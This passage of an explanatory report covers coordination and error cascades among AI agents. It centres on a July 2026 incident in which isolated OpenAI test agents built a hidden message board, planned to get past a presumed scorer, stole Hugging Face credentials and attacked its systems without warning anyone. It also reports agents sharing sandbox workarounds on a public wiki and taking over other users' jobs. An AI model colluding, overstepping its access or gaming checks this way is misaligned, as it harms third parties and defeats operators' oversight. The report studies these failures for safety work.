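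In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models. Each agent knew only the payoffs and that the other players ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 meant the result of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game, so they cooperated more than the equilibrium predicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game.

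Sinishaw and colleagues connect these scores to superrationality, but the models might cooperate just as much with a partner they knew to be different from themselves. Ruling that out would require testing the same models against such a partner.

Copies did well when they had to make the same choice, but several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 when they had to make different choices, because both copies kept picking the same option. Larger groups also did badly. With two teams and three possible actions, nearly every model tested scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, although the two strongest models were not tested because of the cost.

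Stronger models have the same difficulty when they need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could handle six jobs and server B could handle two. A status report still listed A as broken, but the agents also saw a record of a successful job there. Four of the five models sent almost every job to A. Each agent used the evidence sensibly, but when all nine chose A, six jobs were completed, three failed, and B, which held a quarter of the total capacity, went unused. An agent at A had a 6 in 9 chance of success, while one that switched to B would have been certain to succeed.

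Telling the agents how many others were competing didn't solve the problem, but giving each a different random number did for two of the models, even though nobody told the agents what the number was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's groups went from 6 completed jobs to an average of 7.25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's went from 5.04 to 7.25. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose it when the number was higher. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol's average dropped to 5.12 because whole groups switched to B together. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose A. In 1995, *Adaptive Load Balancing* described the same crowding in much simpler learning programs, where agents that shared their information all chose the same lightly loaded resource.

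None of this is an association. The agents with different numbers divided the work well, but each would have made the same choice if the other eight had not existed. Still, an operator can find it hard to distinguish the outcome from an agreement. If copies can fit their actions together without communicating, a lack of messages does not show that they are acting independently.

### Agents with different users

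*Worse Together* measured coordination problems between different users' agents in 77 scenarios. In 25 of them, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight, and their shared budget was too small for all the jobs. The study compared separate agents with one coordinator that handled everyone's requests. Each score is a share of the best achievable result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
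|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped a great deal but did not close the gap. One reason may be that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Oddly, overall results were usually better on nights with these takeovers, so a group score alone would have made the behaviour look like good teamwork.

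More communication didn't always help, either. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81% without them, when they could still read shared patient notes. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but often hadn't read it yet. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 45.5% for simply trying again.

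In these experiments, agents affected one another rather than merely behaving alike. But the experiments couldn't have shown a lasting association, because each run started afresh. An agent that took over someone's job one night faced no consequences the next. Successful cooperation was largely arranged from outside. Agents sharing a queue for merging code achieved about 80% of the best result by themselves, and 97% once they all knew the order of priority and a lead agent announced which change to drop.

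### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents had weeks to form ties. People set up the agents and then mostly watch. By default, an agent visits every half hour and follows a file of instructions to check the feed and perhaps comment or post.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents were active. A chain of about three replies connected a typical pair of agents, much as in human networks, but Holtz points out that short chains also occur in networks with no social life. Replies from both sides are a better sign of a relationship, and only about 20% of the reply links ran in both directions, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and a third of all messages were exact duplicates.

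Over a longer period the ties looked even weaker. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had become inactive more than two days before the end. Only 3.3% of links ran in both directions, though this figure is probably somewhat too low because the data left out some replies deep in long threads, where replies to replies appear. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also found unusually little mutual exchange.

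Much of what the agents had in common came from their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step in the checklist. Agents don't form an association just by following the same file, even if thousands of them start upvoting as a result.

*From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. The study covers 4,434 of the busier posts from an 11-day period. The odds that a post's author and another agent had a repeated two-way exchange were more than twice as high when comments asked the author for a reply. This association appeared when a language model identified the requests, but not when a keyword search did. Abolhasani and colleagues don't claim that the requests caused the exchanges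 or that the ties were durable, and 11 days would be too short to show durability.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and didn't adapt to those they talked to. These objections were the closest that agents on Moltbook came to holding each other to a pattern of behaviour, but they only count as enforcement if the offender changes its behaviour.

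A lack of memory may explain much of the weakness. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook agents kept no lasting memory from one session to the next. An agent that can't remember who let it down can't punish them, so *q* is effectively 0 between sessions. The threshold 1/(1 + *q*) is then 1, and no agent that discounts the future at all can meet it. Agents that keep records of their partners would face a lower threshold, so Moltbook's first weeks are poor evidence of how such agents would behave.

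## The July 2026 incident in which isolated agents organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation found a way to leave one another messages, divided up work, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set them up as a group. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they did work for one another and followed shared rules some of the time. New coordinators took over when old ones stopped running. This is probably the clearest known case of agents forming an association against their operator's intent.

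Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Their report came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

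About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Impossible tasks, a shared service and near-identical agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

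Some tasks had no solution because the flaw didn't allow the required attack. ExploitGym's creators estimated the share at roughly 30–40%. In its own tests, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI had allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

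OpenAI meant the agents to have no links to one another, and each ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore see traces of one another there and leave text for others to find.

The agents involved were also very alike. About 95% ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that looked too cryptic for a stranger to follow, perhaps because the writer and the reader were copies of the same model with similar problems. But similarity alone did not make an agent join. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if there were only 20,000, no more than 6% took part.

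### From a request for help to an attack

On the night of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. It went by PHASEONE10841, a name it took from its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought. A few agents had begun using another part of the store about five hours earlier, but the newer board soon became far more popular.

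Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". The founder of the board told later agents about the check as established fact. OpenAI ran no such check, but most of what the group did over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past it.

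The founder was also the first agent to take an interest in Hugging Face. On 9 July it noticed a restricted dataset there, with records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and considered asking on the board for credentials. The next day another agent found some that worked and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

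Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, the agents still had no general way to get impossible tasks marked as solved.

### Names, coordinators and a successor

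Agents chose names and mostly kept them. Many names contained a task number, which helped agents with the same task find each other and form teams. Based on the labels agents gave their messages, about 37,000 were for sharing information or ideas, about 19,000 were for requesting something, and fewer than 4,000 were for coordination, such as assigning work or asking others to wait.

One agent did much of the managing. It arrived about ten hours after the board opened, with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted its findings. The newcomer thanked its "predecessor", decided not to repeat work the notes covered, and began handing out jobs.

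The successor at first sent about 20% of all assignments on the board, and about 10% over its active periods. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. After those agents stopped running, another agent took a leading role on 13 July.

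An association can survive that kind of turnover only if something outlasts its members, and here the board kept the names, notes and conventions of agents that were no longer running.

The conventions did not all spread by imitation, and copies of one model can evidently arrive at the same custom separately. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Clear copying came later, when an agent adopted the idea within seven minutes. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

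### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. Several agents agreed to disable the software they were supposed to attack, hoping an easier version would replace it. If this failed, they could not get the original back. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board only after they had finished, too late to help them. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left.

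One volunteer promised to run a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. The agent that had first suggested reporting on the scorer removed its own reporting script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. Another agent accepted a test that might crash it and was not heard from again. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

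Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, so they had little to lose, though volunteering looks like altruism and some of the agents called it that. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing and thinks its test would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. By volunteering, it would expect to lose 0.02 passes and add 0.3, so it should volunteer if it gives other agents' success even a tenth of the weight of its own. One agent with a very large budget left argued similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

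The threat of punishment, which sustains cooperation in repeated games, seems to explain little of the agents' cooperation here. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents taking from the board while leaving the general work to others. Most agents shared information with no clear benefit to their own task. A general cheat would have helped nearly all of them, so they had a common goal, and their training had probably made them ready to work with other agents.

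### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents working on the same files and services could easily get in each other's way, so they developed a few rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, call a "hold" to make others wait, or announce a plan and invite a "veto".

The rules sometimes worked well. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to replace. When the file disappeared and the owner did not answer, a teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

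At other times they were close to useless. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when no one replied in time. Holds worked only if other agents were willing to respect them. Another agent called a hold on some shared code and then discovered that someone had changed it anyway, so its next job would have run the wrong program. It suspected that a reckless or malicious agent had made the change.

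The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message, since anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had posted as another by mistake and set off an action nobody had intended. Soon afterwards an agent introduced digital signatures. An agent that uses them publishes one key and signs each message with a matching key that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the published key to check the signature.

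Nineteen agents published keys within about two and a half hours, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. The agent that published the first key signed 90 of these, and three agents signed only one each. A signature shows that a message came from whoever published the key, which gives an agent the lasting identity that reputation depends on. This works only if others check the signature, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking.

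These rules protected the group's work from its own members. Agents monitored one another for broken holds, false names and unkept promises, and objected when they found them. They rarely objected to the cheating or the attack, which OpenAI would have wanted to stop. This mutual policing made matters worse for the operator because it helped the agents collude more effectively.

In one exception, an agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to a researcher to request a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the plan had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it had apparently helped with the attack while objecting to one method on ethical grounds.

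### Why agents joined, and whether any warned people

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
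| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it was their share | 25 |
| To get their target software reset | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large. Most agents joined because they hoped to find something useful for passing the test, and only a quarter joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. But the low figure for helping others may understate the group's influence, because an agent can follow an example without listing it as a reason. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it."

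Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks the agents made one another's behaviour worse by example, but points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents that were inclined to misbehave, as well as encouraging them. Separating the two effects would take an experiment in which similar agents are randomly shown the board or kept from it.

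Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely changed what they did. One identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

None of them warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few treated the board as the proper authority, including an agent that found an exposed private key and asked the other agents to contain the problem. The transcripts cover the vast majority of agents on the board, so the search is fairly strong evidence that hardly any tried, even though AI systems carried it out.

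Agents sometimes speak up when other agents misbehave. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 24 of 100 agents objected when others cheated, though those agents had an explicit ban on cheating and a channel for complaints.

### The warning signs

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that agents were communicating before the attack began.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
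|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left notes asking for a missing file, and others found them | The notes grew into a first message board |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
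| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity took the store offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Agents had a new board the next day |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and disclosed the incident on 21 July |

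Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The June alert is the most telling, because people did see the message board. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the takeover of the store as a security flaw and repaired it. The repair removed the board but did not remove the tendency to build one. OpenAI had trained its research model while the first board was in use, and new instances of the model built another within about a day.

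OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system that reads agents' chains of thought, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is true, an earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. In June the staff on call had the information and the power to stop the run, but judged that they didn't need to.

### How much the incident can show

Nearly all the agents came from one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes the improvised message boards resulted from this training. Its models learn to divide work through an official collaboration tool, but a later review found rare cases in training where agents used unofficial channels instead and were rewarded for it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases,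 such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became much more common.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents from different companies, or agents without such training, would organise themselves in the same way. This is only partly reassuring, because companies have good commercial reasons to train agents to work together. OpenAI is also not the only company affected. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs that were supposed to be separate.

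The agents also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same factor had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have attacked, with fewer examples to follow and less help.

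It is hard to tell how much the coordination achieved. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, partly because some experiments used up the agents that ran them. But they say that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. For example, the agents spent days trying to predict when their computing environments would reset, and repeatedly announced patterns that turned out to be wrong. The investigators relied heavily on AI analysts, which may have made the group look better organised than it was. Anderson adds that in Anthropic's experiments, coordinated groups found about as many software flaws as separate agents did for the same amount of text processed.

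### The wiki message board

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues described another case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were doing research tasks on the web. They were supposed to have read-only access to websites, but they turned a little-used German programming wiki into a place to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. There may have been fewer agents than names, since one agent can use several.

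Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies and told one another where to find them. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

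So impossible tasks are probably not a necessary condition. These agents seem to have been short of time, and copying an answer was faster than finding it. In both cases, one agent's work could help many others, and the agents had somewhere to write it down.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues, quoted by Clark, write that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company stepped in. If so, someone there knew of the wiki about two weeks before the July tests resumed. Willison reports that Reuters' sources said officials had learned of it some weeks before the September report. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident but disputes that it was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database.

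Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believe the wiki agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Within days of the report, volunteers found more websites that agents had used in the same way, some with activity from before or after the original six weeks.

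## How one system's failure spreads to others

The July agents could have come to believe in the nonexistent transcript check either by reading the founder's messages or by drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. An error that agents pick up from one another is a cascade, a failure that spreads through the links between systems. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share something, such as a model, a supplier or a misleading source.

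### Telling cascades and common causes apart

An operator can distinguish a cascade from a flaw that both agents share by cutting the link between them, which stops only the cascade. Similarly, changing one agent's answer shows whether the other agent depends on it or is only similar to it.

An error that reaches every agent at once can do far more damage than an error that starts with one agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave teams of agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put misleading information into either the input shared by all the agents or the input of one agent. Across six ways of organising a team, the shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at one agent lowered it by about 2–4 points. In one team where every agent could talk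 to every other, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

This experiment shows that a team can cope quite well with one misinformed member and still fail badly when all its members are misinformed. It used a shared input, so it doesn't measure the effect of a flaw in a shared model.

### The simplest model of a cascade

Suppose agents work in rounds. An agent with an error passes it to each neighbour with probability β and then drops it, though it can pick it up again later. Whether errors multiply depends on β and the pattern of links.

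That pattern can be written as a matrix, with a 1 wherever one agent can pass something to another and a 0 everywhere else. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which errors would multiply each round, in the long run, if every link passed on every error. Since a link does so only with probability β, the actual factor is βλ. Errors grow if βλ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. (May's stability limit also comes from an eigenvalue.)

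For example, a hub agent might exchange messages with nine workers that don't contact one another. If each agent passes an error to each of its contacts with probability β, an error in the hub spreads to 9β workers on average, and they pass back an average of 9β² errors. Errors therefore multiply by 9β² every two rounds, or 3β per round, so λ is 3.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the error after one round | 1.8 | 3.6 |
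| Errors returned to the hub after two rounds | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Growth factor per round | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| What happens to errors | They die out | They grow |

Agents may also keep an error for more than one round, which gives them more chances to pass it on. If δ is the chance that an agent drops its error in a given round, the number of errors grows when βλ is greater than δ. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the same rule for diseases, with δ as the recovery rate. If the agents in the example drop only half their errors each round (δ = 0.5), the number of errors grows even at β = 0.2, because βλ is 0.6.

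In every published model of how viruses spread, the eigenvalue is the only feature of a two-way network that affects the threshold, according to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010). The virus's own properties affect the threshold only through a constant.

### Errors at the hub and errors at a worker

The threshold doesn't depend on where an error starts, but the damage does. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, work out the hub-and-worker case exactly for a virus that each computer can catch and pass on only once. Their formulas give these results for one hub and nine workers:

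| Where the error starts | Agents affected on average, β = 0.2 | Agents affected on average, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| At a worker | 1.5 | 2.7 |

An error at the hub can reach any worker in one step, which has probability β, but an error at a worker has to pass through the hub to reach another worker. The probability of both steps is β², which is only 0.04 when β is 0.2 and 0.16 when β is 0.4.

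The gap was much larger in real teams of agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it. They compared planting it in the hub with planting it in a worker, using two frameworks (software packages for building agent teams).

| Framework | Agents affected when the error starts at the hub | Agents affected when it starts at a worker |
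|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A likely reason is that workers follow their manager's instructions, while the manager is free to ignore what a worker reports. A model with a single β for every link leaves this out. Suppose nine workers accept everything the manager sends them, but the manager accepts only a tenth of what they send back. Errors then multiply by 9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 every two rounds, so they eventually die out. But a single error from the manager still misleads all nine workers at once, and an operator who checked only the threshold would miss this risk.

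Xie and colleagues also planted the notice in teams built with six frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up with the error in every run, and in the sixth, 89% did on average. Some teams had a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the error. The teams had only three or four agents, though, and agents tend to trust their own instructions, so an ordinary mistake might well spread less easily.

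### When later agents correct errors

Errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent wrote a new answer after receiving the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and gave each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based partly on reference facts and partly on an AI judge. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 in the three-agent chains and from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains.

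Some of the improvement came from which model wrote which answer. LLaMA-3-70B had the lowest error score of the three models, and the published averages match only if it always wrote the third answer in these runs and GPT-5.3 always wrote the first. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it answered first. So later agents probably did reduce errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

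They tracked individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| A true claim became unsupported or disappeared | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

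In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, even though the error score improved. The deletions and overcorrections help explain this, because the agents removed some correct details along with the mistakes. A single agent given relevant documents answered more accurately than the three-agent chain.

Adding more agents to a chain may not keep reducing errors. Suppose each agent passes on 60% of the error score it receives and adds 0.1 of its own. As the chain grows, the score approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Jamshidi and colleagues also planned chains of five and seven agents but report results only for two and three, so it is unclear at what length the improvement would stop.

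Their agents had different information from those of Xie and colleagues, which is why the two sets of results may look inconsistent. An agent that knows something about photosynthesis can recognise a false claim about it, but it may have no way to check a claim that a data source has changed. The insurer's assessor has the same problem, since it can't tell from the record that the reader guessed the date. Adding more agents with the same record would not help.

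### How many links a group can afford

Adding links between agents lets them compare answers, but it also gives errors more ways to spread. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a group can have enough links to be accurate but not so many that errors spread.

In one example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own. If each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Each added link also increases the spread of errors. With *k* neighbours per agent, the growth factor for errors is 0.12*qk*, where *q* is the chance that an agent accepts an error it receives.

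| Chance of accepting an error, *q* | Growth factor with 16 neighbours | Numbers of neighbours that are accurate enough and keep errors from growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

If agents accept errors too readily, no number of links works. The operator has to make the agents more accurate or more sceptical instead.

Niu and colleagues then simulated 21,000 cascades and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the error. With *q* at 1/3, outbreaks happened in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours and 19.6% of runs with 30, which gives a growth factor of 1.2. So crossing the threshold made outbreaks more likely, but most errors still died out.

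If each agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, extra links make each link weaker and the growth factor stays the same. This fixed limit is probably less realistic for AI agents, because an agent can send one message to twenty others almost as easily as to one.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented tasks. They planted a false answer in one copy and varied the number of neighbours.

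| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that accepted the false answer at once, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 |

The number rose only because more agents saw the false answer. The researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source was and labelled other agents' reports as 80% reliable. The model followed these numbers in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents with weaker sources could accept the error. The experiment confirms that links between agents increase exposure to errors, but it shows little about how easily agents mislead one another in normal work.

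### Where the linear model fails

The rule about βλ comes from a linear model, in which twice as many errors produce twice as many new ones. This assumption is reasonable when errors are rare but fails once many agents are affected, because an agent that is already wrong can't become wrong again.

In the example with nine workers, an average of 1.44 errors return to the hub under the linear model when β is 0.4. The actual chance that the hub gets its error back after two rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁹, or about 79%. Since this is below 100%, the error eventually disappears even above the threshold. In a team of ten, "growth" therefore means that errors last longer. The hub has the error an average of 4.8 times before it disappears, compared with 1.4 times when β is 0.2.

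One-way pipelines are a more serious problem for the rule. Their largest eigenvalue is 0, because nothing an agent sends comes back to it, so the rule predicts that errors will always die out. Errors do die out, but only after passing through the whole pipeline. In one test by Xie and colleagues, a meaningless code word planted in a one-way chain of five agents reached about 92% of them.

The rule can also be too pessimistic. In a large ring where each agent has two neighbours, λ is 2, so the rule predicts that errors will grow when β is 0.6. But if each agent can pass on an error only once, as in the model that Draief and colleagues use, the error reaches an average of 1.5 agents in each direction and stops, even in a ring of a thousand agents.

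Copies of one model are a problem here, as they are for May's result, because their responses are not independent. If all nine workers always respond in the same way, a β of 0.4 still means that an average of 3.6 workers accept an error, but all nine accept it 40% of the time and all nine reject it 60% of the time.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by measuring each agent separately. Yu and colleagues recorded how much of an error in each agent's input reached its output, then traced the error along every path through the team. This works for one-way pipelines because it adds up the damage along each path and doesn't depend on errors circulating. They predicted which conditions would let errors through most strongly, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.85 with the real results (1 is a perfect match). Methods that ignored the steps in between reached 0.58 at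 best. However, the new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, so it is more useful for finding a team's weak points than for estimating how much harm an error will do.

### Sudden collapse in networks that depend on each other

Failures can spread through lost services as well as false information. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009, a preprint of work published in 2010) studied two networks that rely on each other in this way.

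Each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and the two depend on each other. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected part of its own network. When some nodes in A fail, their partners in B fail too, which cuts other nodes in B off from its largest connected part. Those nodes then fail, along with their partners in A, and the process continues until no more nodes fail.

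Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first failure, *k* the average number of links per node within a network, and *S* the share still working at the end. For large random networks:

One network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

Two dependent networks: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working part of its network. It appears squared in the second equation because the node's partner needs such a link too.

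When *S* is small, the expression in brackets is close to *kS*. In a single network, halving the working part therefore halves the support for it, and a small working part can survive. In two dependent networks, halving the working part cuts its support to a quarter. Below a certain size it can't sustain itself, and it shrinks to nothing. The equations give the following results when *k* is 4:

| Nodes lost in the first failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two dependent networks |
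|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The pair collapses when *p* falls below about 2.455/*k*, while a single network lasts until *p* falls to 1/*k*. An operator who watched the system pass through the first three rows would have little warning of the fourth. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes isolated networks declining gradually and dependent ones collapsing abruptly.

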